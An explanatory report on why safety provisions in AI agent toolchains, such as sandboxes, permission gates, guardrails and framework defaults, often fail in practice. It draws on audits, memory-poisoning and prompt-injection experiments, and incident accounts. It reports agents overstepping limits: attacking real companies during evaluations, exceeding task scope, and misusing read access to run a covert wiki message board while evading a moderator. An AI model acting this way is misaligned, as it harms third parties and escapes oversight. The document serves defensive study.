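# Gaps between nominal and effective safety provisions in AI agent toolchains

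## What does it mean for a safety provision to exist but not work?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses actions, and the program carries them out through tools such as a shell (a text interface for running commands), a database, a browser or an email account. The agent's toolchain is everything between the model and the world, including the program that runs the loop, the tools, the credentials and settings they rely on, and the environment they run in. Developers build safety provisions such as sandboxes, permission prompts, content filters and logs into the toolchain because a mistaken or manipulated agent can delete files, spend money or send private data to strangers.

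Such a provision can appear in the documentation and in the settings file, and the people responsible can believe in it, while it fails to stop the actions its designers had in mind. The problem is older than AI. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force that flaws in a commercial operating system would let an ordinary user with programming access subvert its "nominal security controls". A nominal provision, in the sense used here, is a safety provision as someone has documented it, configured it or believes it to operate. The effective provision is what it actually prevents under real operating conditions. (Students of industrial safety draw a related line between work as imagined and work as done.)

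Ordinary use rarely shows whether a safety provision works. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called security "a negative kind of requirement" because it means preventing all unauthorised use, which can be proved only by showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. They added that normal use seldom includes attempts at improper access, so an unwanted path into a system goes unnoticed. A company can therefore run an agent for months without an incident and learn very little about whether its sandbox would block improper access.

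### From a request to an effect

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The program assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and their arguments, a description of the working environment, and the user's message. It sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. In this case, the model returns a call to the shell tool with a command that prints the README. The program runs the command, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. A later tool call writes the diagram into the file. The cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a final message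 and the turn ends.

The model only produces text. A file changes because a program acts on that text, and a control can be placed at each step between the text and the change.

A guardrail is an instruction, filter or classifier meant to stop unsafe text or actions. Instructions sit in the prompt, while filters and classifiers examine the model's input or output. The permission layer comes next, between the tool call and its execution. It consists of rules and approval prompts, and it can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. Engineers call it a policy gate when a component outside the model makes that decision for every call. The boundary between guardrails and permission layers blurs in practice. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for terminal agents, reports that many production systems have a second language model review each proposed command before it runs.

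Once the command is running, the sandbox (its execution environment) limits which files, processes and network destinations the agent can reach. For example, it might let the shell write only to the project folder, whatever the command's purpose. Logs record what happened but do not prevent anything by themselves.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data sources. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes it as the de facto standard. A server offers tools, and a host, the application that the user runs, connects to servers through components called clients. The MCP architecture page makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies and consent, so the permission layer is in the host. The MCP specification also requires explicit user consent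 for all data access and operations, and it warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution.

The NSA quotes the protocol's documentation on these requirements: "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." A host can still exchange messages with a server even if its developers never built the consent screen. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* (2026) reports that the MCP revision dated 28 July 2026 shifts critical security responsibilities from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

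### Five kinds of gap

A product may support a safety provision and describe it in the manual, but leave it off until somebody turns it on. The MCP standard describes authorisation but makes it optional, and the NSA finds that many implementations omit authentication entirely. Others check who is connecting but don't distinguish permission to read a record from permission to delete it. Someone who reviewed only the standard would not discover that these checks are missing.

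A provision may also be present but switched off. Anderson's example was GCOS III, an operating system for a Honeywell computer. The hardware had a bounds register to keep each user's program within its own area of memory. But a program had to call the supervisor, the operating system's privileged core, to read or write data on a device, and most of the supervisor ran with the bounds check suspended. An agent's owner can create the same problem by turning off approval prompts for one long job and not turning them back on afterwards.

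In other cases the control works, but the agent can act outside it. Bolin writes that, as of January 2026, the Codex sandbox applied only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers ran outside the sandbox and had to enforce their own guardrails. The prompt describes the sandbox's file permissions and network access, and a reader could easily assume from this that the sandbox covers the whole agent. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) gives a subtler case, in which an agent in a sandboxed container has permission to start the company's build-and-deployment pipeline. The pipeline runs on another machine under another identity, with production credentials and wider network access. The agent can therefore change a live system without breaching the container.

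A check can also receive every action and decide wrongly. *Agenra* (2026) describes a language for writing authorisation rules, whose core has machine-checked proofs, and acknowledges limits to what the proofs cover. If an attacker has compromised the company directory, the directory can return the wrong address, and the monitor will correctly follow its rule and let the message go there. The monitor also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. Tool labels create a similar weakness. An MCP server can mark a tool as read-only or non-destructive, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog states that every such label is a hint, which clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. By default, an unlabelled tool is treated as potentially destructive, but this offers no protection when a permission layer approves everything labelled read-only and a server mislabels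 a tool. A sound decision can also become outdated. The NSA notes that a server a user has already approved can often gain new capabilities or data access without new approval.

The remaining possibility is that a provision detects a problem correctly but nobody acts on it in time. A classifier flags a transfer and the alert enters a queue, but the data has left before anyone opens it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of protection "compromise recording" and compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet, which doesn't stop a thief from taking the papers but does let the owner know they were taken. They accepted that this can be enough when the owner can still limit the harm, for instance by replacing a military plan that the enemy has seen. They doubted it would be enough for computers, since a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the records of it. *AgentBouncer*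 (2026), a defence for software engineering agents, makes the same distinction between a monitor that decides before an operation proceeds and one that observes events and reacts afterwards.

One incident can involve several of these gaps, but distinguishing them is useful because they need very different repairs. A better classifier can't catch a tool call that bypasses it, and closing the bypass won't correct a rule that approves the wrong recipient.

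### The classical standard for an effective check

Anderson's panel was working on how the Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer when some of them would be able to write and run their own programs. Designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment in which violations were accidents, so their controls contained errors and did not stand up to anyone who meant to defeat them. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which would check every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. The list can be pictured as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations (read, write, execute) in the cells.

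The mechanism that implements the idea must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for designers to ensure that their analysis and tests are complete, since otherwise nobody can know that it meets the first two requirements. GCOS III failed all three. It suspended the bounds check in supervisor state, so the check was not always invoked. The whole supervisor could be regarded as the check instead, but it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson considered the success of several penetration exercises enough to show that the system was not tamper-proof.

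Under the rule on invocation, Anderson wrote, any programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By that reasoning, an MCP server outside the sandbox is part of the agent's protection, whether or not anyone examined it as such.

Several designs from 2026 apply the reference monitor to agents, but they differ in where they put it. *Agenra* checks tool calls, whose names and arguments have meanings the application declares in advance. *Tether* argues that shell commands have no such fixed meaning, so it traces system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system, and infers from them whether the command is reading, copying or uploading something. *Kairos* argues that a monitor at the level of tool calls receives only the actions an agent declares, so it places the monitor at the boundary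 through which all input and output must pass. For example, a call to run a test script may not mention that the script opens a network connection. A lower-level monitor covers more of what the agent does but has less information about what each action means. *Kairos* concedes that whether an effect is authorised often depends on where data came from, which its monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance.

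The requirement of smallness is hard to meet when a language model makes the decision, as it does in *AgentBouncer* for requests outside its prepared profile. The model may be useful, but nobody can currently analyse its behaviour completely, so it cannot give the assurance that Anderson wanted.

Saltzer and Schroeder turned experience of this kind into eight design principles, three of which matter most here. One of these, complete mediation, requires a system to check authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They asked designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier decision, because the authority may have changed since. *AgentBouncer* remembers decisions for the rest of an agent's run, and it can extend an approval to everything below a given resource, such as all the files in a folder. The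 gain in speed may justify this, but a reviewer should check these remembered and extended approvals first.

Least privilege means that every program and user has only the privileges the job needs. Goel describes an agent by four components: the model, its tools, its execution environment and the authority available to it. Risk arises when that authority exceeds what the task requires and the agent can use it through its tools. The excess authority often comes with the environment, as when a container holds cloud credentials that any command can use. In an experiment, Goel gave an agent built on GPT-5.1 both file tools and a shell for tasks that needed only the file tools. The agent went beyond the task's intended scope in four of ten runs, which shows that an agent may use surplus authority, but ten runs are too few to estimate how often.

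Fail-safe defaults refuse anything that hasn't been permitted, including cases nobody considered. An allowlist follows this principle by permitting only the tools, commands or destinations on it. Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to discover because they tend to block something legitimate and a user soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden things tends to let something through, which nobody may notice.

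Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. In their view, a violation signals possible trouble, and that part of the design should be reviewed carefully.

### Why an average rate of prevention misleads

A simple calculation shows how the gaps combine. The numbers are invented for illustration and describe no real product. Let c be the share of an agent's risky actions that pass through the check, d the share of those that the check recognises as risky, and e the share of recognised actions that something then stops. The share prevented is

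c × d × e.

The value of c falls when a provision is absent, switched off or bypassed, d falls when the provision makes wrong decisions, and e falls when nothing acts on its correct decisions.

| Invented case | c | d | e | Prevented | Not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original toolchain | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 85.5% | 14.5% |
| A new tool sends some actions round the check | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 72% | 28% |
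| The same new tool, with perfect recognition | 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 20% |
| Original toolchain, half of the recognised actions not stopped | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 42.75% | 57.25% |

Adding the tool nearly doubles the share of risky actions that succeed, even though the check is unchanged and would still score 90% if tested on its own. Improving the check can't make up the loss, because even with perfect recognition the toolchain would be less safe than it was without the tool.

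The 85.5% figure is an average over a particular mix of actions, so it predicts future results only if the mix stays the same. If an agent made ten independent attempts at something harmful, each with a 14.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.855¹⁰, or about 79%. Real attempts are not independent, because agents and attackers can learn from a refusal. An agent whose command fails tries another way of finishing its task, and an attacker who gets no result from one hidden instruction writes a different one. Either may find the tool that c leaves out. Every later attempt can then use that tool, where the check prevents nothing, and the average no longer applies.

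A safety provision can fail without malice. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes a study of agents that carry out transactions through tools. Blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly in most settings, because the agents found other unsafe routes. The remaining tasks can't all be counted as harmful, because the measure also counts a task as a failure if the agent safely fails to finish it. The result comes from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues say it needs independent replication.

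*Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) cites adaptive attacks that reached a 50% success rate against eight defences designed for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. A defence's score on a fixed list of known attacks is therefore a weak guide to its performance against someone who keeps changing the attack.

Against an opponent who searches for gaps, it matters more whether any unchecked route leads to the harm, and how much effort it takes to find. Saltzer and Schroeder called the effort needed to get around a mechanism its work factor. One can calculate it for a short password by counting the possible guesses, but they warned that it is very difficult to estimate reliably for a route created by an implementation error.

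## Are the protections switched on by default?

A protection doesn't stop an attacker if nobody has turned it on. Developers build agents on frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code, and the makers of these frameworks are the first to decide which protections are on. *The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, June 2026) reports an audit of three frameworks: LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK.

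### An audit of three frameworks

Hossain and colleagues drew up six principles for containing an agent. They rated frameworks on each principle as "native default" if the protection works without configuration, "configurable" if a developer has to set it up, or "absent".

| Principle | What it requires | LangChain | AutoGPT | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of reasoning and execution | A policy gate between the agent's plan and its actions | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
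| Capability scoping | Fixed tools, parameter ranges, rate limits and an expiry time for each session | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
| Memory integrity | A check on every entry before it reaches long-term memory | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Layer-transition validation | Checks wherever data passes between perception, reasoning, execution and memory | Configurable | Absent | Configurable |
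| Authenticated communication | Verifiable credentials on messages between agents | Absent | Absent | Configurable |
| Runtime monitoring | A detector that follows the agent's actions and triggers containment | Configurable | Configurable | Configurable |

Two raters used documentation, source code and published security studies to score the 18 combinations, and a third helped to settle disagreements. The two raters' agreement was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. None of the 18 combinations was scored as a native default. Ten were scored as "configurable" and eight as "absent".

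The scale records whether a mechanism exists, not whether it works, and a "configurable" rating is sometimes generous. AutoGPT was rated configurable for monitoring because a person can watch the agent, although the principle calls for an automatic detector. The OpenAI Agents SDK received the same rating for authenticated communication despite having no cryptographic verification. A developer who turned on everything available would still fall short of the principles as written. The SDK's memory score, by contrast, is harsh, because the SDK had no memory layer to corrupt until a developer added one. Hossain and colleagues also observe that AutoGPT, the most autonomous of the three frameworks, had the fewest safeguards, but three frameworks are too few to establish a pattern.

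To find out whether a missing check matters, the researchers built a simulated agent in LangChain that decided welfare claims. The correct rule was to approve anyone with an income below $40,000 and a household of more than two people. A small model, Qwen-2.5 with 3 billion parameters, decided 90.8% of claims correctly, averaged over three runs of 40 claims. The researchers then added one false policy note to the agent's memory at the eleventh claim, with an instruction to deny applicants from "Region B" with incomes under $30,000. Wrongful denials in Region B rose to 88.9%, and overall accuracy fell to 55.8%.

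Larger models were no better at resisting the false entry. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o got every targeted decision wrong, although their overall accuracy fell only from 100% to 87.5%, or five wrong decisions in 40. The damage was even harder to see in overall accuracy when the rule was more complicated, with five conditions. GPT-4o-mini's overall accuracy slipped from 92.5% to 90%, while wrongful denials in Region B rose from 25% to 87.5%. In its abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, *The Containment Gap* calls this corruption "invisible to standard monitoring". That is true only if monitoring is limited to the overall figure, because an office that counted denials by region would see the corruption.

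The researchers tested two remedies. A memory validator, which compared new entries with fixed text patterns, reduced corrupted decisions to zero for four of the five models and to about 17% for GPT-4o-mini. A policy gate compared each tool call with an allowlist and a set of permitted folders. The researchers tested it with 100 disallowed requests: 50 to read files outside the permitted folder, 25 to contact unauthorised services and 25 to change protected files. The gate blocked all 100, which had all succeeded without it, and added about 0.13 milliseconds per call.

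The gate's perfect score is weak evidence because its rules covered exactly the three kinds of request in the test. The test does show that a basic gate adds almost no delay, so speed is a poor reason for leaving one out. Hossain and colleagues accept that rewording can easily defeat the validator's text patterns, and that neither remedy catches a series of steps that look harmless but cause harm together. They also offer a proof that a policy gate and validated memory together prevent any single false entry from causing lasting violations. But the proof assumes a validator that rejects every hostile entry, and theirs did not.

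All the claims were synthetic, the researchers used only one random seed for each commercial model, and LangChain was the only framework they ran. Their estimate of 8,900 wrongful denials a month applies the small model's rate to an invented caseload of 50,000 applications. The experiments show that an unprotected memory can be enough to redirect an agent's decisions, but not how often this happens in real offices.

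### A warning that nobody connected to a stop

Wang argued in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (September 2026) that agent frameworks by default almost never stop an action that their own review has flagged as dangerous. Many agents review their plans before acting, but their designers added this step to improve the quality of the work. A review that finds something dangerous may therefore produce a critique for the next round of planning without halting anything.

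Wang writes p_d for the probability that the review flags a malicious step and p_e for the probability that the program halts on that flag, which correspond to d and e in the earlier calculation. The share of attacks that succeed is then at least

1 − p_d × p_e.

If p_e is zero, every attack succeeds, however good the review is. Raising p_d by 10 percentage points lowers this bound by only 10 × p_e points, so a better detector helps little until someone sets up the system to block what it detects.

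Wang planted a malicious step in an agent's plan and ran the same review in two modes. When the review raised a flag, the program logged it and carried on in advisory mode but stopped in enforcement mode. Across a pool of commercial and open-weight models, attacks succeeded 48.3% of the time in advisory mode and 10.8% in enforcement mode. For five commercial models tested separately, the success rate in enforcement mode was between 0% and 2%. Enforcement wrongly halted only 4 of 250 harmless runs. Some of the remaining failures came from flags the program couldn't read. On a larger set of 200 tasks, attacks on xAI's Grok-4.3 still succeeded 31.7% of the time because its reviews often contained no verdict the program could recognise.

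This is good evidence that connecting a flag to a stop helps, but much weaker evidence that deployed frameworks receive a safety flag and execute anyway, because advisory mode ignores flags by design. Three of the five "frameworks" (Reflexion, ReAct and Tree of Thoughts) are published methods for organising an agent's reasoning. Wang inspected the source code of the other two, AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16, and then wrote simulations of how they behave. Wang found no built-in setting that halts a run when a reviewing agent raises a safety concern, so the halt was missing by default, which agrees with the audit. Developers who wanted one had to write it, and the inspection does not show how often companies using those frameworks had done so.

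The formula also fits the results badly. With p_e near zero it predicts that almost every attack succeeds, yet fewer than half did in advisory mode. With full enforcement and Wang's measured detection rate of 71%, it predicts that at least 29% succeed, and the observed figure was 10.8%. Wang attributes the shortfall in advisory mode to agents that stop or abandon the task by themselves. A better formula would include s, the share of attacks that succeed when the program ignores every flag:

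s × (1 − p_d × p_e).

With s at 48.3%, the pooled result implies that enforcement stopped about 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. That is a large benefit, but the baseline is far less dramatic than the one Wang describes.

The attacker in these experiments was also unusually powerful, because it could edit the agent's plan and reinsert the malicious step after each revision. When the malicious instruction instead arrived in a tool's output, as in an ordinary prompt injection, only 1.8% of attacks succeeded, even in advisory mode.

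Wang's broadest claim, that no deployed framework has such a halt, conflicts with product documentation. According to OpenAI's documentation from March 2026, a guardrail in the OpenAI Agents SDK that detects a violation triggers an error and halts execution. LangChain has changed since the version Wang inspected. NVIDIA's documentation for its guardrails add-on, as of June 2026, describes a LangChain component that skips the model call and ends the loop when an input check fails. Both stops work only if a developer attaches the guardrail. In the OpenAI Agents SDK, tool guardrails also don't cover the built-in shell, computer-use and file-patching tools.

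### What vendors turn on

Vendors' documentation is the most direct source on current defaults, though it describes intended rather than tested behaviour. For coding agents, the table below uses Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* for Codex, and pages from two smaller vendors, CodeBuddy and Bike4Mind (*CLI Sandbox*). For libraries, it uses OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* and *Sandbox Agents*, and LangChain's documentation.

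| Product | Default | What the user or developer must do | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell sandbox off | Turn it on and, on Linux, install two packages | Anthropic, October 2026 |
| Codex on the user's machine | Sandbox on, with network off and writing confined to the workspace | Nothing, unless the task needs more access | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| Codex in the cloud | Isolated container, offline once the agent starts work | Nothing, unless the task needs the internet | OpenAI, June 2026 |
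| CodeBuddy Code | Depends on settings and installed components | Check the settings and turn the sandbox on | CodeBuddy, August 2026 |
| Bike4Mind's command-line agent | Sandbox off, network filter off | Turn on each of them | Bike4Mind, July 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK: sandbox | Basic agent runs without one | Choose the sandbox version, then in beta | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK: approvals and guardrails | Part of the library, but not attached to an agent | Write them into the application | OpenAI, November 2026 |
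| LangChain: human approval | Part of the library, but not attached to an agent | Import the component and add it | LangChain, May 2026 |

Two leading coding agents therefore have opposite defaults for the same kind of protection. Claude Code's sandbox has been off by default since at least October 2025, when Anthropic's documentation told users to turn it on themselves. Permission rules still apply without the sandbox, and a person or (in auto mode) a classifier reviews some commands. But these controls apply before a command runs and don't restrict what it can do once it is running.

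The sandbox can also be off when a user has enabled it in the settings file. Anthropic explained in October 2026 that if a component is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless someone has set another option that makes it exit instead. On native Windows, commands always ran without the sandbox.

A Bike4Mind user who turns on the sandbox but forgets the network filter gets only part of the protection. When Anthropic introduced its own sandbox, it argued that effective sandboxing must limit both file and network access, because an agent with open network access could send out sensitive files.

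Customers of hosted services may have to set up isolation themselves. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* (September 2026) advises Agents API customers to run workloads in isolated machines and allow outbound traffic only to approved destinations.

Neither Hossain and colleagues nor Wang counted how many deployments keep the defaults. Users of a framework with every control off by default may turn them all on, and Codex users can turn off both the sandbox and the approval prompts with a single option. The share of deployed agents without these protections could therefore be much higher or lower than the tables suggest.

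### Should safety be optional?

The most obvious reason to leave a sandbox off is compatibility. Anthropic lets users exempt programs that can't work inside its sandbox, such as a command that manages Docker containers. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default security policy prevents one of the sandbox's components from creating the isolation it needs. OpenAI warns that Codex's sandbox may not work inside a container, and in that case advises users to rely on the container for isolation and run Codex without its own sandbox. A product that refused to start in all these cases would lose users who already have adequate isolation elsewhere.

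Agents also need different protections. According to OpenAI, a workflow that only requires a short reply and no lasting workspace can do without a sandbox. Limits on file access would do little for a customer-service agent whose only tool cancels orders. It needs a check on which orders it may cancel, and the makers of a general-purpose library can't write that check because they don't know the business. Nor do they know a benefits office's eligibility rules or which machines a security tester's client has agreed to have tested. LangChain (April 2026) accordingly offers custom guardrails that give the developer "full control" over validation and safety checks.

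A default can also serve one interest at the expense of another. As of June 2026, Codex did not export activity logs unless the user opted in, and OpenAI's stated reason was to keep local runs self-contained. This helps privacy but makes incidents harder to reconstruct.

Hossain and colleagues reply that optional safeguards create a predictable gap, especially when people without security expertise build systems for the public. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports their argument. A developer who doesn't know that a control exists won't turn it on, and ordinary use is unlikely to reveal the omission.

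The compatibility argument is weaker because Codex runs on the same operating systems as Claude Code and starts with its sandbox on. The argument that a library's makers don't know the application is stronger. They may not know which cancellations are legitimate, but they could still make any tool with side effects wait for approval until the developer decides otherwise. In OpenAI's example for the Agents SDK, the developer has to mark the cancellation tool as needing approval. Codex is stricter with connected apps and MCP servers, where it always requires approval for a tool whose definition labels it destructive.

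Permissive defaults are hardest to justify when someone has chosen a protection and it fails to run. In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, as of October 2025, a check that could not run (because of an invalid model name, for instance) reported no violation, and the application continued. OpenAI called this "fail-safe mode", the reverse of what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by the term, and offered a strict mode that raised an error instead. Continuing after a check breaks may be acceptable for a filter on off-topic questions, but it is hard to defend for a check on payments or deletions. By contrast, OpenAI states that when Codex's optional automatic reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

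Users can switch off even a protection that is on by default, so an organisation that depends on it has reason to make it compulsory. OpenAI says that when it runs Codex internally, its managed settings permit only the sandboxed modes and its network policy requires approval for unfamiliar destinations. Anthropic lets administrators enforce the Claude Code sandbox for every developer, but they must also set the option that stops the program when the sandbox cannot start.

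## When does a sandbox actually contain an agent?

An agent can damage systems outside its sandbox even when the organisation has made the sandbox compulsory and confirmed that it started. "Sandbox" can refer to several mechanisms, each of which separates the agent from some things and leaves it connected to others. How much harm the agent can do depends largely on the connections that remain.

### What each mechanism isolates

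Programs depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, start other programs and use the network. Containers, kernel-level restrictions and virtual machines differ mainly in how they treat the kernel, while a network filter controls only traffic.

| Mechanism | What it isolates | What stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Gives a program its own view of files, processes and network connections | The host machine's kernel, and any folders or devices that the operator passes in |
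| Kernel-level restriction | Makes the kernel refuse certain operations to a program and anything it starts, such as writing outside one folder | The kernel, the user's account, and every file and service that the rules leave open |
| Virtual machine | Runs a complete operating system with its own kernel | The hardware, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines), and any connected folders or networks |
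| Network filter | Limits which destinations a program can contact, and sometimes which kinds of request it can send | Whatever a permitted destination can do with the requests it receives |

A flaw in the host's kernel can defeat a container or a kernel-level restriction, because the agent's code uses the same kernel as everything else on the machine. Code that took over a virtual machine's kernel would still have to defeat the hypervisor, which is usually smaller and has fewer interfaces to attack, so virtual machines are a common choice for running untrusted code. But they use more memory and make the user's files and tools harder to reach, so a kernel-level restriction is often more practical for a coding agent that works directly in a user's project folder.

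Products can combine these mechanisms. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, sells a sandbox for code that agents write or run. *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox*, published by Compare the Cloud, describes the sandbox as a Linux container inside a small virtual machine, with a firewall outside the virtual machine where the code can't touch it. This helps make the firewall tamper-proof, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

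A strong barrier between the agent and the host doesn't protect the rest of the internet if the network is open. The default policy that Vercel documented in March 2026 gave a sandbox unrestricted access to the public internet, which was convenient for installing software. Customers could block all outgoing traffic or permit only certain domains. When Vercel later offered hackers $1 million to attack the product, it acknowledged that agents can escape containment without crossing a virtual machine's boundary, because one network path that the designers failed to account for is enough.

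### Limits on execution and limits on authority

A limit on execution determines where an agent's code runs and what it can touch on that machine, while a limit on authority determines what other systems will do at the agent's request. Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent in a well-built virtual machine and gives it a password for the customer database. If the password permits deletion, the agent can erase every customer's record with ordinary requests. The virtual machine still confines the agent's code, but the database is on another machine and has received a valid password. Goel's agent with permission to start a deployment pipeline was in the same position.

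Keeping the password inside the sandbox creates a further risk. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* points out that malicious code can copy a credential stored there to another service, where someone can use it long after the sandbox has stopped. Vercel recommends storing the credential outside the sandbox and having the firewall add it to outgoing requests. The firewall can first check a request's destination, path and method.

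This prevents the agent from giving the password away, but not from using it. If the firewall checks only the destination, the support agent can still delete every record while the sandbox is running. To prevent that, the company needs a rule that blocks deletions or a database account that can't make them. The article is a vendor's description of its own product, but the same limitation applies to any proxy that supplies credentials on an agent's behalf.

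Counting the credentials an operator has issued can also understate an agent's authority, because an agent with open network access may find more credentials or reach services that require no password. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026, for example, the agent used sandboxes that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, although Modal's own isolation held, according to a statement by its chief technology officer reproduced in Willison (2026).

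Sandboxes can fail in three general ways without the agent breaking the isolation itself. The environment may not be configured as its operators believe, a permitted service may reach further than the agent should, or trusted software outside the sandbox may act on what the agent writes.

### The environment is not configured as believed

The settings that close off a sandbox's network can be spread across a virtual machine, a cloud account and a partner's infrastructure, and nobody may be responsible for checking them all. Even a single setting can be ambiguous. For example, someone might leave an allowlist empty to block all traffic, but the program that reads it might apply no filter and let everything through.

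Some of the clearest examples come from cybersecurity evaluations, in which a developer asks a model to attack computers set up for the purpose. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations, and all six involved Irregular, an outside company that supplied the test environments.

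Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines had live internet access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and writes that neither company knew about it until the review in late July. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the mistaken belief had lasted about three months.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company that shared its name with a real website and attacked the real company instead. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The models got into the organisations' systems with basic techniques,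 such as exploiting weak passwords, and Anthropic found no use of complex vulnerabilities.

The prompt's sentence about internet access had no effect on the network, and because it was false, it probably made the incidents worse. A model told it is offline has a reason to treat a real website as part of the exercise. For example, Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning early in the run that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, and never revisited that conclusion.

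The false statement doesn't fully explain the models' behaviour. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real and carried on anyway, although in two it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Only the research model stopped after concluding that its target was real.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That reasonably describes how the network came to be open, but it is less convincing for the runs in which Opus 4.7 continued. Anthropic also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have accessed the internet if the prompt had clearly explained which systems were in scope. A clearer prompt might have helped, but a closed network would have stopped all three models whatever they concluded about their surroundings.

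Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate can't be treated as the probability that a model will misuse an open connection, because Anthropic doesn't report how many of the runs had one.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August 2026. In a statement quoted by The News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access during an evaluation, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and the test as a capture-the-flag exercise. An unnamed source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said that the model also changed the company's internal systems. The quoted statement does not include what Meta had told the model about its network access, so it is unclear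 whether a false statement contributed, as one did at Anthropic.

Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, including checking every internet path before the evaluations and monitoring the logs during them. The first is fairly simple, since someone can try to reach an outside address from the machine the agent will use. This tests the network itself rather than anyone's description of it.

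Sometimes a product's own wording leads users to overestimate its sandbox. According to VPNCentral's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration*, Amazon Web Services responded to a report about network access in one of its sandbox modes by clarifying the documentation instead of issuing a permanent code fix. This narrowed the gap between the nominal and effective provisions without strengthening the sandbox. Customers who read the new wording can choose a stricter mode, but those who set up the product earlier may never see it.

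### A permitted service reaches further than the agent should

The person who writes an allowlist may not know everything the services on it can do. In the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, the agent reached the internet through a flaw in a software-package service on its allowlist, as GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) explains.

Agents can use a permission for something other than its intended purpose. OpenAI had given agents web access for research tasks, and they used it to turn DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers, into a message board. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen discovered this in August 2026 and published their findings in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises their investigation.

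The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* explains that OpenAI meant to let its agents read websites but not write to them. Its filter relied on the convention that certain kinds of request only retrieve information. Most websites follow this convention, but a wiki running old software did not, so the agents could edit its pages through a permission intended for reading. Investigators also found messages about a separate weakness in how the filter recognised approved destinations.

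According to Willison's timeline, the agents began posting on DSEwiki on 24 May, and a moderator started removing their pages on 2 June. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names at the end of the alphabet. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst in early July. The messages suggested that the agents had limited time for their tasks and were leaving answers for one another.

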